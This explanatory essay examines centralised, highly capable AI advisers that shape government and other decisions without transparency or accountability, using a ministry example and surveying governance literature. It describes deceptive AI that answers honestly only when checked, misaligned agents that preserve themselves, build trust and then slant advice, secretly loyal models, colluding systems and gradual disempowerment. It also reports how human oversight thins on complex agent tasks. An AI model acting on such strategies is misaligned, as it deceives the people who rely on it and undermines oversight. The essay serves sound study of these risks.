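# Centralised superintelligent systems that influence human decisions without transparency or accountability

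## What the concern is and the terms it depends on

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems already answer questions, summarise evidence and recommend actions to people who then decide. The concern is that if one or a few such systems became far more capable than the people they advise, and a large share of a society came to rely on them, their tendencies could shift many decisions in government, business and private life. Outsiders would be unable to see how the advice was formed, and nobody would have to answer for the result. This could happen even if the advice were accurate and people felt no pressure to follow it.

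Suppose a ministry must decide whether to fund a national programme to retrain workers who have lost their jobs. Its officials ask an AI model to review the research and draft the options for the minister. The state's auditors will examine whether the programme gives value for money, the opposition will look for weaknesses in the decision, and journalists will report on it. All of them consult the same model. The model has a leaning, meaning a consistent tendency to favour one option where several are reasonable, and in this case it leans towards funding. The officials recommend the programme, the auditors find the reasoning sound, the opposition's researchers find little to attack, and journalists cite the same few studies as the ministry. The minister sees what look like several independent opinions in agreement, but the same model shaped all of them.

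### The four conditions

The concern combines four conditions, each of which can hold without the others: the system is centralised, it is more capable than its users, it influences their decisions, and it does so without transparency or accountability.

A centralised system is one model, or a few models under few controllers, on which a large share of people or institutions rely for decisions. *Automatic Authorities* (Lazar, 2024) examines automated systems that substantially determine what people may know, what they may have and what their options will be. Lazar measures the power of these systems by its degree (how large and robust the effect on a person is), its scope (how much of that person's life it reaches) and its concentration (how many people are subject to it). A low degree of power can matter a good deal where concentration is high. Lazar's example is an evenly divided electorate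 in which someone can sway each voter by a fraction of a per cent. For illustration, if ten million voters are evenly split and one in two hundred switches to the same side, that side wins by 100,000 votes. Benn and Lazar, in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, likewise find that objections about privacy, exploitation and manipulation have more force against the structure as a whole than against one party's dealings with another.

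Without centralisation, the ministry has only the problem of a client with a poor adviser. If the auditors use a model with different tendencies, they will probably reach different conclusions from those in the ministry's paper, and somebody will ask why. But the second model has to differ in substance, because two products trained on much the same data may have the same tendencies.

The extreme form of superior capability is superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Suppose instead that the model reviews research about as well as the ministry's own economists. One of them can redo the work in a fortnight and notice that two unfavourable studies are missing. If nobody checks, the problem is carelessness, which a competent manager can correct. That problem still matters, and Lazar already regards chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude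 as fairly clear cases of systems that exercise power over their users. But with a superintelligent adviser, the economist could do her job conscientiously and still fail, either because she cannot follow the analysis or because she can follow every step but cannot tell what a better analysis would have included.

As of October 2026, nobody has publicly demonstrated a system that far exceeds the best humans across nearly all intellectual work, so a superintelligent adviser remains hypothetical. The strongest AI models can solve hard specialist problems in fields such as mathematics and programming, and they outperform most professionals on many well-defined tasks. But they also make mistakes that a competent person would avoid, and longer projects still depend on people to set the aim and catch errors. The available evidence about AI influence therefore comes from systems weaker than a superintelligence.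 Experiments in which people follow a current model's advice provide evidence about people and that model, but applying the results to a superintelligent adviser requires further argument.

Influence is any change in what a person believes or chooses that a system's output causes. If the ministry runs the model as a trial and seals its output until after the vote, the system has no effect on this decision, even if it is brilliant, opaque and used all over the country. The only remaining questions are about the cost and security of the trial. Removing a condition generally leaves a smaller problem, but a system that could transfer the money itself would be an exception. It would not need to influence the minister, and the danger would be loss of control over an automated actor, which is a different problem from bad advice and quite possibly a larger one.

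Now suppose that the developer publishes tests showing that the model favours funding, that the auditors can repeat those tests, and that a parliamentary committee can summon the developer and penalise it. The minister can then discount the model's advice much as she discounts a lobbyist's. This is a great improvement, but one adviser still openly holds enormous sway. Lazar would still object, because he thinks good ends are not enough to justify power over others. Those who hold it must also exercise it through proper procedures and have the authority to hold it. Publishing the model's leaning doesn't settle whether a private company should have that much say over public spending.

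### Persuasion, nudging and manipulation

A correct answer about train times counts as influence, so the word carries no accusation. What matters morally is how the influence works.

Honest persuasion offers a person reasons she can inspect, weigh and reject. The model might set out all the studies of retraining, state that it favours funding, explain why, and describe the evidence that would count against its view. This may well change the minister's mind, but she still makes the decision.

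A nudge changes how options are presented without removing any of them. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, uses the standard example of a workplace pension. More employees end up in the plan if the employer enrols them by default and lets them opt out than if they have to opt in, although they have the same choices either way. An employer could try to avoid the nudge by making every employee tick a box, but the wording of the question or the order of the answers might still influence the result. The same applies to an AI model's answer, which has to mention some option first and describe it in some words. How much these details matter is in dispute. Koralus worries about nudging at the scale that AI permits, but he points out that systematic framing effects of any size are hard to find and that at least one of them fades with trading experience. He also cites an argument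 that no evidence for nudging remains after correcting for publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more often than negative ones. Controlling how options are presented therefore does not necessarily mean controlling what people choose.

Manipulation is harder to define. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, describe online manipulation as the use of information technology to influence a person's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. Covertness is essential to this account because a person can adjust for an attempt to sway her only if she knows about it. Susser and colleagues accept that manipulation may cost people money, but they argue that its deeper harm is the loss of autonomy, which can occur even when the decision turns out well. If the minister funds the retraining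 programme because the model played on her fear of a hostile headline, her autonomy has been undermined even if the programme is excellent.

The account also helps to sort nudges. An employer that announces a pension default on a form anyone can read hides nothing. But if software picks a default for one employee because his records suggest that he never reads forms, the nudge is hidden and exploits a known weakness.

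Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, objects that manipulation is sometimes overt, so hiddenness cannot define it. A colleague who openly lays on guilt seems to be an example. Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence instead. The disagreement matters for AI because of a related question about intent. If covert influence requires somebody who means to hide it, then a leaning that arose by accident in training would not count as manipulation, even if it affected the ministry exactly as a planted one would. Cardiff University's *Unpacking Manipulation for the Digital Age* warns that generative AI raises the risk of manipulation that nobody intended. Both overt and unintended cases fit a definition of manipulation as influence that works by bypassing or exploiting a person's judgement, often without the person noticing.

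It doesn't require a lie either. Suppose researchers have published six sound evaluations of retraining programmes, three of which found gains in employment and three of which found none. A briefing that accurately describes only the three favourable ones would pass a line-by-line fact-check but leave the reader believing that retraining works. Governments already use true statements to steer people. Koralus mentions official messages that encourage people to obey a law by telling them how many others do.

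A summary is a problem when the reader reasonably takes it to be representative and it is not. Omission alone is not the problem, since every one-page briefing leaves things out. Lazar expects AI assistants to select, condense and narrate information for their users, and he holds that they cannot do this neutrally where people disagree about which information matters. If he is right, it is too much to ask that an adviser have no leaning, and more practical to ask whether the people affected can find out what the leaning is.

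### Transparency

Most AI ethics guidelines call for transparency, but they differ on what it requires. *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a review of these guidelines, found the principle in 73 of 84 documents, more than any other. The documents varied greatly on what developers should disclose, including source code, the use of data, a system's limitations, the laws that apply to it, and investments in AI. *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency* (2023) collects seven definitions of transparency from different fields and proposes an ideal in which people have the tools to decide for themselves whether a system and its decisions deserve trust.

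*Moral transparency of and concerning algorithmic tools* (Hayes, van de Poel and Steen, 2022) defines transparency as a state of affairs in which relevant and understandable information about something is available and accessible to a particular audience, and is sufficient for that audience's purpose. Transparency therefore depends on who needs the information and why. If the developer released the model's internal numerical values, a specialist team at the audit office might learn something from them, but a journalist with a deadline would not. The relevant information may also lie outside the model. The auditors might need to know which version the ministry used and what was in its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message and which the user usually cannot see.

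Hayes and colleagues identify three sources of opacity, the opposite of transparency. An owner may keep information secret, either to protect intellectual property or to stop people from gaming the system. The audience may lack the technical skill to understand the information it receives. Or the system may be so complex that even experts cannot follow it. A disclosure law can address secrecy, and an audit office can hire people with the missing skills. Neither remedy resolves complexity, which seems the most likely of the three to grow as systems become more capable.

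Hayes and colleagues also distinguish transparency from openness, which is an attitude of whoever holds the information. A well-meaning developer can disclose a great deal that helps nobody, and a leak can inform the public against the developer's wishes. Suppose the company behind the ministry's model publishes a statement that the model is neutral on public spending. The statement is relevant, easy to understand and free to download. But if the auditors cannot test it, they have only the company's word, which is not enough to establish whether the ministry received slanted advice. Transparency about influence therefore depends on what is shown, to whom, and whether that audience can check it.

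### Accountability

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which may be a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, and the forum can pose questions and pass judgement. The actor may face consequences, either imposed by the forum or resulting from its findings. This definition is narrower than everyday usage, in which "accountability" is often general praise for well-run institutions. Bovens needed a test that an arrangement could fail because he wanted to establish whether European Union officials were accountable to anyone.

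First, the actor tells the forum what it did and why. The forum then questions the actor, and may challenge both the information and the conduct. Finally, the forum judges the conduct, and the actor may face consequences. Scholars have disagreed about whether possible consequences are essential to accountability. Bovens thinks they are, because the possibility of sanctions distinguishes being held to account from merely providing information. He prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because some effective forums, such as ombudsmen, often have no formal power to punish. An audit office, too, may expose waste and then depend on parliament to put pressure on the minister.

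Transparency falls short of accountability by this test, since information can be available without any particular body having to scrutinise it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) reports that scholars who apply Bovens's framework to algorithms also consider transparency necessary but not sufficient for accountability. AI researchers still use the framework. *Accountability Capture* (2025) applies it to record-keeping, on the grounds that any record can support accountability if it helps someone give an account to a forum.

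In the ministry's case, the minister is an actor with a forum, because Parliament can demand her reasons, question them, condemn them and perhaps end her career. The model's developer may have no such relationship with anyone. It may publish a long safety report to the public, but it chooses when to publish and what to include. Such a report fails Bovens's test because the company has no obligation to explain itself, and no forum can question it or impose consequences. The model can produce an explanation whenever a user asks for one, but it faces no consequences if the explanation is wrong. Responsibility is also hard to trace when officials wrote the question, one company trained the model and another perhaps wrote its standing instructions. Bovens described the same difficulty in large public bodies, where it is called the problem of many hands.

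Bovens treats accountability as retrospective. Officials may behave better because they expect questions, but the questions come after the act. This is one reason he distinguishes accountability from control, a wider notion that includes giving orders in advance. The delay is tolerable for a retraining programme, which a later government can close. A more awkward problem is that the ministry's forums (the auditors, the opposition and the journalists) prepared their questions with the same model the ministry used to prepare its answers. The minister can explain, the committee can question her and the auditors can report, all on schedule, without anyone asking about the three studies that the model left out.

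## How writers on AI governance have described the danger

The ministry's model favours funding the retraining programme. Writers on AI governance would mostly agree that this is a problem, but they disagree about who, if anyone, wants the programme funded. Some suspect that the system may be pursuing a goal of its own. Others suspect that someone secretly biased it, or blame the officials who came to depend on it or whoever designed the way it presents options. In one influential account, nobody in particular is to blame. The choice of explanation affects the remedy, because searching for conspirators won't correct a bias that no one intended.

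### The system itself

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version of the view that the system itself could steer human decisions. He expects a superintelligence's abilities to include social manipulation, meaning great skill at modelling and persuading people. Such a system could recruit human helpers, talk its keepers into releasing it, or persuade a government to adopt a policy.

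Bostrom starts from the premise that intelligence and goals are independent, so a highly capable system could have almost any goal. He adds that almost any goal gives a system reasons to acquire resources and to stop people from switching it off. If the system is much better at persuading people than they are at resisting, it can get them to do what it cannot do directly. He concludes that confining it to a computer would not make it safe for long.

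An obvious precaution is to build a system that only answers questions, which Bostrom calls an oracle. The ministry's model is close to one. Bostrom thinks an oracle is easier to contain than a system that acts for itself, but its answers still affect what people do. If its operators checked a random sample of answers and found them all correct, they could be fairly confident that most of the rest were correct too. But a deceptive oracle might answer honestly only when it expected that someone could check the answer. The auditors can verify the employment figures in the ministry's briefing, but they will find it much harder to verify the judgement that retraining is the best use of the money, which the minister's decision depends on. Bostrom also warns that an honest oracle would give great power to whoever controls it, and that person might not use the power for the common good.

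In Bostrom's account, centralisation results from a race. One project gets so far ahead of its rivals that it can dominate the world, and it may then form what he calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. He thinks a singleton could prevent wars and other failures of coordination, so it need not be bad, but the outcome depends on its goals. In the ministry's case, a popular product is enough to cause centralisation without a race.

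In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that training models to imitate people or to earn rewards, as developers now do, can produce misalignment, meaning that a system pursues goals its developers did not intend. They expect a misaligned agent to try to preserve itself, because it cannot achieve much once someone shuts it down. Until robots are common and dexterous, it would also depend on people for energy and hardware, which would give it a reason to influence them.

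A superintelligent system has to persuade fewer people where power is already concentrated. In a government or company with a strong hierarchy, persuading the leaders is enough, because they direct everyone below them. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a dictator who advances an AI system's goals in exchange for technological or political advantages.

If an AI tries to persuade someone who resists, that person may expose its plan. Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI could reduce this risk by spending a long time earning someone's trust, then giving a slight push when that person was already choosing between two options. For a government ministry, this might mean years of excellent briefings followed by a slanted one, and reviewing the AI's past work would only make officials more confident in it.

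This argument requires a system that has lasting goals, plans over long periods, conceals both, and is far more persuasive than people. Bengio and colleagues cite evaluations in which GPT-4 was at least as persuasive as humans, and compare a superintelligence with an intelligent adult who talks a child into something against the child's interests. But the adult's advantage is smaller if the child can ask another adult, and a minister normally has other advisers. The argument is therefore much stronger if those advisers all rely on the same system.

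Bengio and colleagues propose an alternative called "Scientist AI", a system that explains observations and estimates probabilities without pursuing goals in the world. It might tell the minister that retraining has a 60 per cent chance of raising employment, without recommending a policy. Even a forecast can influence events, as when a predicted election result changes how people vote. The designers would therefore ask the system for predictions about an imagined world in which it does not exist or has no effect. A separate safeguard would withhold answers whose influence would breach ethical guidelines. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that someone could still turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and feeding it the results. The proposal would remove the system's own motive for slanting advice, but people would still choose which questions to ask.

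### A hidden human principal

A model may also serve someone its users know nothing about. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) consider how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize control of a country. People who take power by force have always needed help from soldiers, officials and others who might refuse. If AI systems that obeyed a handful of people could do that work, the plotters would need far fewer human allies, and refusal would no longer protect the public. Davidson and his co-authors conclude that advanced AI could make coups possible even in established democracies.

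Some of the routes to centralised control that writers on AI governance describe are fairly open. A head of state might replace staff with AI systems that obey only the leadership, or the executives of one company might keep the most powerful capabilities to themselves. A secret loyalty is harder to see, because it involves deliberately training a model to advance the interests of a particular person or body without disclosing this.

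If the chief executive of the company behind the ministry's model owned a chain of training colleges and arranged for the model to favour retraining, that would be corruption but not a coup. A hidden loyalty could be far more dangerous if the armed forces, police and ministries all relied on the model. The coup argument therefore requires that AI systems can replace the people who might refuse, that institutions will trust those systems with the work, and that the loyalty will go undetected in testing by everyone outside the plot. Davidson and his co-authors recommend audits for secret loyalties, rules against helping with coups, and wider access to powerful capabilities so that no small group has them alone.

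This danger can combine with the one Bostrom describes. Someone who uses AI systems to seize power removes most of the people who could oversee those systems, and so has to trust them. If the systems turn out to be misaligned, that person may have already done the hardest part of an AI takeover.

### The institution that relies on the system

Some writers think there is cause for concern even if the model has no secret goal and nobody has tampered with it. The philosopher John Danaher (2016), in *The Threat of Algocracy*, examines what happens when public bodies rely on algorithms to make decisions. He adapts an older argument about epistocracy, or rule by those who know most. In outline, it runs as follows:

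1. Some public decisions have better and worse outcomes, whichever procedure produces them.
2. In some areas, algorithms can identify the better outcomes more reliably than people can.
3. If only outcomes mattered, public bodies should let the algorithms decide in those areas.
4. But a legitimate public decision also requires that people can take part in it and understand the reasons for it, and complex algorithms make this difficult.
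5. Public bodies that rely on such algorithms may therefore get better results while their decisions become less legitimate.

Danaher considers both resisting the algorithms and accommodating them, either by having people review their results or by improving people's ability to understand them. He doubts that resistance or accommodation would succeed without giving up other things people value in public decisions.

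The fourth premise is the most open to challenge. Citizens already accept decisions they cannot follow, such as a regulator's approval of a new medicine, partly because other specialists can examine the trial data and object. If no human specialist could follow a superintelligent adviser's reasoning, this check would disappear, and Danaher's argument would be much stronger than it is for the algorithms of 2016.

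Lazar's account of the systems he calls automatic authorities also concerns legitimacy. Roughly, he thinks power belongs to a system rather than the people who run it if the system can substantially affect someone, could have done otherwise, and is outside any other agent's effective control. Software that applies fixed rules doesn't meet these conditions and is only a tool. The developer holds the power if it can adjust the ministry model's leaning, but the model itself may hold the power if the leaning came from training and nobody can correct it. Lazar doesn't think a model has to be conscious or morally responsible to hold power.

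Lazar's example of contact tracing during the COVID-19 pandemic involves neither a hidden goal nor persuasion. Phone apps that warned people of possible infection could work properly only through a Bluetooth system that Apple and Google had developed. The companies chose a decentralised design that protected privacy but could not support health authorities' manual tracing. Lazar leaves open whether they struck the right balance, but he objects that the health authorities of democratic countries should have made the decision.

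Lazar wants those who govern through AI to meet standards similar to the rule of law. They should treat like cases alike, and people should be able to understand and contest decisions and remove those who persistently misuse their power. The authority to govern an important institution should also come from the people it serves. His argument doesn't depend on superintelligence, so it is easier to support with existing cases. But it also applies to search engines and social media feeds, so readers learn little from it about what greater capability would add.

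### The designer of choices

Koralus is concerned with the people who decide how an AI system presents options. He thinks its users face a dilemma. If they refuse its help, they may lose their agency because they cannot cope with complicated choices, especially in competition with people who accept it. If they accept, they may lose their autonomy by gradually letting the system set their priorities, a condition he calls "autocomplete for life".

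Traditional nudges had the advantage that many people experienced the same one. If every bottle of a fizzy drink carries the same health warning, shoppers can discuss it and object to it. An AI system could show each person a different framing, which Koralus argues would leave them with no shared experience on which to base a complaint. A general notice that the system might contain nudges would help little, much like a cookie banner. Personalisation therefore conflicts with transparency. Even Cass Sunstein, the legal scholar best known for defending nudges, says officials owe citizens transparency.

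Koralus also argues that a central adviser can stop a society from learning. Science and markets correct mistakes because many people try different things and learn from the results. If one adviser filters everyone's options through the same view of the world, people have fewer chances to discover that the view is wrong. Default pension plans, for instance, often put savings into index funds, which follow the whole market. This may suit most people today, but if conditions change, employees who have never had to think about investing may be slow to react.

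Outsiders also have an incentive to exploit a central system's criteria. Companies already sell services to help clients appear in ChatGPT's answers. A chain of training colleges could commission studies designed to be picked up by a ministry's model, and so influence the minister without access to the model or its developer. Koralus points out that models trained on the same data can be influenced in similar ways even when they come from different companies.

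He proposes AI that asks questions the way a good philosophy tutor does. In his view, a person's judgement remains her own if it would survive the relevant questions she might go on to consider. He imagines someone in a hurry who means to order fish and vegetables, then sees a large sign showing the most popular dish and orders that instead. If, on reflection, she would reject popularity as a reason, the sign has interfered with her judgement. The AI he proposes might have asked the minister whether she would still fund retraining if half the evaluations had found no benefit.

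But a model with a leaning could ask only the questions that retraining would survive. Koralus accepts that a tutor's own opinions guide the choice of questions, and that someone trying to mislead can look much like someone trying to help. He therefore also wants people to own and control their AI systems, with strong privacy, and to choose among competing systems and sets of questions. His proposal relies heavily on these conditions, because a single company that asked everyone the same carefully chosen questions would still have great influence.

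### Nobody in particular

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their societies even if every AI system did what its users asked. They say economies and governments serve people reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and because they depend on human work. A government cannot completely ignore the taxpayers, soldiers and clerks it needs. In the United States, workers have received about 60 per cent of national income for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent of the economy.

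Kulveit and colleagues argue that as AI replaces human work, institutions depend less on people. They compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which need less tax from their citizens and can become less responsive to them. As this dependence weakens, incentives that already reward harmful results meet less resistance, and AI systems may pursue those results more effectively than people did. The economy, culture and the state also affect one another, so companies that gain economic power can use it to influence laws and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could permanently lose the ability to direct resources or influence outcomes.

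Politicians might increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to draft them and what existing law means. Elections would continue and ministers would still sign the bills, but a committee that wanted to review the advice might need another AI system to do so. Governments and companies could adopt this arrangement without being forced to, because those that insisted on careful human review could fall behind their competitors. Auditors could find that a ministry's model follows its instructions faithfully and still overlook how much officials rely on it.

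*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise classifies gradual loss of control as an unintentional process involving many agents, with no single agent or event to blame. This is hard to reconcile with Bovens's definition of accountability, which requires an actor who must explain its conduct. Lazar, for his purposes, also restricts power to agents, although he accepts that social structures help determine who has it. On his approach, competition between companies could harm people without itself exercising power over them. A parliament can question each company about its own decisions, but none of them decided on the overall result.

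Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that these accounts leave out much of how societies respond to pressure. He examines Kulveit and colleagues together with a scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which manipulation by AI assistants, surveillance, economic disruption and other harms accumulate until society collapses. He argues that both include only the feedback that makes matters worse, and omit the people who notice what is happening, organise against it and change its course. Technologies have often provoked conflict, and people's reactions depend on how they interpret a technology as well as on its effects.

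Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection, arguing that a remedy in one area can create dependence in another. If a government taxed AI profits to pay an income to people who had lost their jobs, for example, those people would rely on the state, while the state would no longer rely on their work. This shows how one response could backfire, but it doesn't show that every response would. Jedlička's objection seems strongest where the harm is easy to see, as when a factory closes. It is weaker against a slant in thousands of legislative drafts, because people cannot organise against a change they have not noticed.

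Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate four steps in the argument that people could permanently lose control to AI: AI systems take over important decisions, people lose meaningful influence, they lose any realistic means of regaining it, and the loss becomes permanent. Each step needs its own evidence. Delegating decisions to AI does not by itself make the loss permanent, since people may still be able to overrule or replace the system. A survey showing that most officials at a ministry consult a model would support only the beginning of the argument. The later steps would require evidence about whether the ministry could change supplier and whether it still employed economists who could do the work without the model.

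Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to measure human influence directly, for instance by tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. They also recommend limits on AI influence, stronger human control over important institutions, and research on keeping whole societies responsive to human interests. They acknowledge that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan.

### How much power advice can carry

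The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, prepared by more than 100 experts and chaired by Yoshua Bengio, is more cautious than most of these accounts. It treats manipulation mainly as a malicious use of AI. It finds that AI-written material can change beliefs as effectively as human-written material in experiments, but that documented use of AI for manipulation is not yet widespread. It discusses human autonomy separately, as a risk to society as a whole, and cites early evidence that reliance on AI can weaken critical thinking and encourage automation bias, a tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. The ministry's case fits neither discussion neatly, because there may be no malicious user and the officials may have thought carefully about everything the model showed them.

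Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, reject the picture of superintelligence behind many of the warnings. They expect AI to spread through society over decades, as electricity did. They also distinguish intelligence from power (the ability to change the world) and argue that organisations can limit a system's power, however intelligent it is, by restricting what it can access, monitoring it and keeping the ability to stop it. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

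If they are right about persuasion, Bengio and colleagues' scenario becomes much less likely, but the ministry's case would be largely unaffected. Retraining is a reasonable policy, and the minister can approve it without acting against her own interests. She only has to accept a briefing that leaves out three studies. The prediction about slow adoption is a more serious challenge, because it would give public bodies time to learn a model's biases before they depended on it. They might not use that time, however, as Kulveit and colleagues think competition would push them to delegate first.

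Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, argues that writers have paid too much attention to how intelligent a system is and too little to what it is connected to. He says an isolated superintelligence can harm no one, whereas Stalin, who was not superintelligent, controlled the Soviet security apparatus and could not have killed a million people from Switzerland. In a scenario from Bostrom's book, a superintelligence designs a deadly microbe and tricks people into making it. Sotos replies that malevolent people with specialised software could do the same thing sooner, so governments should first secure the laboratories.

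This is a sensible argument about priorities in preventing plagues. It is less reassuring about advice, because Sotos counts words among the connections through which a system can affect the world. A model that answers a minister's questions is already connected to the ministry. Blocking that connection, as a government can lock a laboratory, would mean giving up the advice of a system it trusts.

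### Whether a few systems are safer than many

Some people who worry about powerful AI want only a few organisations to build it, under close supervision, while others see that concentration as the main danger.

The case for having only a few AI developers starts with the argument by Bengio and colleagues that less cautious developers create a greater risk of losing control. They also doubt that friendly superintelligences could protect people from a hostile one, because attack may be easier than defence. For example, a hostile system could release an engineered virus, and a vaccine might take months or years to test and manufacture. If one failure could be that destructive, each additional developer adds to the danger. A regulator can also inspect a few companies more thoroughly than hundreds.

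Sotos gives a formula for how quickly such risks can add up. It assumes that N people or systems act independently, and that each has the same probability P of ending civilisation in any year. The median time before one of them does so is ln(0.5) / (N × ln(1 − P)). If P is one in a million, the median is about 231 years for 3,000 actors and about 23 years for 30,000. Sotos uses the formula to argue that adding one superintelligence to a world that already contains many dangerous people might change little. If the superintelligence were no more dangerous than each of the 3,000 actors, adding it would shorten the median by only 28 days. The same arithmetic is also a reason to keep the total number of dangerous actors low.

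An adviser with a hidden leaning can do widespread harm only if many people rely on it. Suppose, for illustration, that a country has 1,000 public bodies and that any AI model has a 1 per cent chance of containing a serious hidden leaning. If all the bodies use one model, there is a 1 per cent chance that they all receive slanted advice. If 100 independent models each serve ten bodies, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one model has such a leaning, but almost no chance that all 1,000 bodies are affected. On average, ten bodies receive slanted advice under either arrangement. With many models, failure is more likely but local, and a neighbouring body that uses a different model may notice it.

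The calculation depends heavily on independence, and similar products may share a leaning. Bengio and colleagues also warn that AI systems might collude, especially if they are copies of the same system with the same goals.

Supporters of a few well-supervised systems must defend their own assumption that the supervisors can understand the systems, don't depend on them for their own judgements, and are free to act against the systems' owners. The ministry's auditors do depend on the system for their judgements. Narayanan and Kapoor object more generally that restricting AI to a few organisations creates single points of failure, and they would rather make society resilient enough to cope when something goes wrong.

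Decentralisation has weaknesses too. Koralus expects competition to improve AI assistants, but users may prefer assistants that agree with them. And if Kulveit and colleagues are right, competition is one of the forces that lead people to hand over decisions to AI. Having many rival advisers would then protect people well against one company's hidden bias but do little to prevent a general loss of human influence.

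The two camps are partly talking about different harms. A system that could help make a pandemic virus needs tight control even if it has only one user, whereas a system that advises ministers becomes more dangerous as more of them rely on it. A government could restrict the most hazardous capabilities to a few developers while requiring public bodies to use advisory systems that differ in substance. But the same general-purpose model may have the hazardous capabilities and also give the best advice.

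### The accounts compared

| Description | Who steers | What is hidden | Preferred remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's superintelligent agent | The system | Its real goals | Give the system safe goals before it becomes too powerful to correct |
| Persuasion of leaders, in Bengio and colleagues | A misaligned agent | Its goals and long-term plan | AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals |
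| AI-enabled coups, in Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar | A person or small group | The model's loyalty, or the group's exclusive capabilities | Audits, rules against helping with coups, and wider access to capabilities |
| Danaher's algocracy | Public bodies that rely on algorithms | The reasoning behind decisions | None that he finds fully satisfactory |
| Lazar's automatic authorities | Whoever controls the system, or the system if nobody does | Sometimes nothing; often the reasons for a decision | Fair procedures, and authority that comes from the people affected |
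| Nudging at AI scale, in Koralus | Whoever sets the framing | The framing that other people see | AI that asks questions and that its users control |
| Gradual disempowerment, in Kulveit and colleagues | Nobody in particular | The cumulative loss of human influence | Measure human influence, limit that of AI, and strengthen human control |

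## How many decisions come to depend on a few systems

A system's advice has little effect on a ministry that seldom asks for it, no matter who or what steers that advice. Dependence usually grows through small changes in how people work, each easy to defend. An official who starts by asking a model an occasional question may end up signing recommendations she could not have produced or checked.

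### From a question to a signature

At first, the official weighs the model's answer alongside what colleagues and published research tell her. She asks because it is quick and costs almost nothing. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports about 700 million weekly users in July 2025, roughly a tenth of the world's adults. Records that *New Scientist* obtained in 2025 show that Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, had asked ChatGPT why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said the same year that he often used AI tools for a second opinion. Neither case shows that a model settled a policy. At this stage an official can easily stop consulting the model, because everyone around her still knows how to do the work without it.

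That changes gradually once the model writes the first draft of every options paper. Drafting is slow and expensive, and the price of automating it can be close to zero. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their assistants, ChatGPT and Claude, to American federal agencies for a nominal dollar. The British government has used a tool called Consult to sort responses to public consultations by theme, with officials checking the results. By the time an official edits a draft, the model has already made many decisions, though the official still makes others.

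Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) gives some idea of how people and a model divide these decisions. It covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, a tool in which Claude acts as an agent, carrying out a task through a series of actions instead of only answering questions. People made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made about 80 per cent of the decisions about how to do it. A model classified the decisions, so the percentages are approximate. This division seems sensible in software, but in the ministry "how to do it" includes which studies to count and how to measure success, and those choices can determine whether retraining appears to work. A ministry can limit the model's influence by having officials write down the question, the criteria and the main evidence before they see a draft.

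After a few hundred good drafts, the model's recommendation becomes the default, and an official needs a reason to depart from it. If the model is right more often than she is, following it is usually sensible. Her incentives also favour following it, because she will have to explain herself if she overrides the model and is wrong, while most of her colleagues will have made the same mistake if she follows it and it is wrong.

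It is hard to tell how much of this comes from better models and how much from habit. In September 2025 Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, said he did not know which explained the growth in automated tasks among the company's business customers (Claims Journal, *Anthropic*, 2025). Later data suggest that habit matters. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, the longest uninterrupted stretches of work in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was steady, without the jumps one would expect if each new model had caused it. A conspicuous failure could reverse the habit, but a system's bias towards one reasonable option may never cause such a failure.

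When the model produces more than anyone can read, people begin to check only samples. The pressure to do so follows from Amdahl's law, a result from computing. If a fraction r of the work stays at its old speed, the whole can never run more than 1/r times faster. Suppose a briefing takes 90 hours to draft and 10 to check. Halving the checking would save 5 per cent of the total. If a model cuts the drafting to one hour, halving the checking saves 45 per cent of the 11 hours that remain. Review has become the obvious place to save time, though it is as useful as before. Human review of code has already become the constraint in Anthropic's own software work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

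Experienced users of Claude Code check its work differently from beginners. New users let it act without approving each step in about 20 per cent of sessions, and this rises to more than 40 per cent after roughly 750 sessions. The Decoder also reports that experienced users interrupt Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of steps compared with 5 per cent for beginners. Anthropic's interpretation is that they have stopped approving everything in advance and instead step in when something goes wrong, though some of the difference may arise because people who trusted the tool less gave up before their 750th session. Intervening this way may be a better use of their attention, but it depends on noticing the problem. That may be easier for a programmer who sees a test fail than for the minister's official, who would have to notice that three studies were missing.

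Complex tasks also get less oversight. Some form of human oversight accompanied 67 per cent of agents' actions on complex tasks, compared with 87 per cent on simple ones. On complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask a question more often than people interrupted it. These questions are a useful safeguard if the model recognises when it is uncertain, but a biased model might not be uncertain about the point that mattered.

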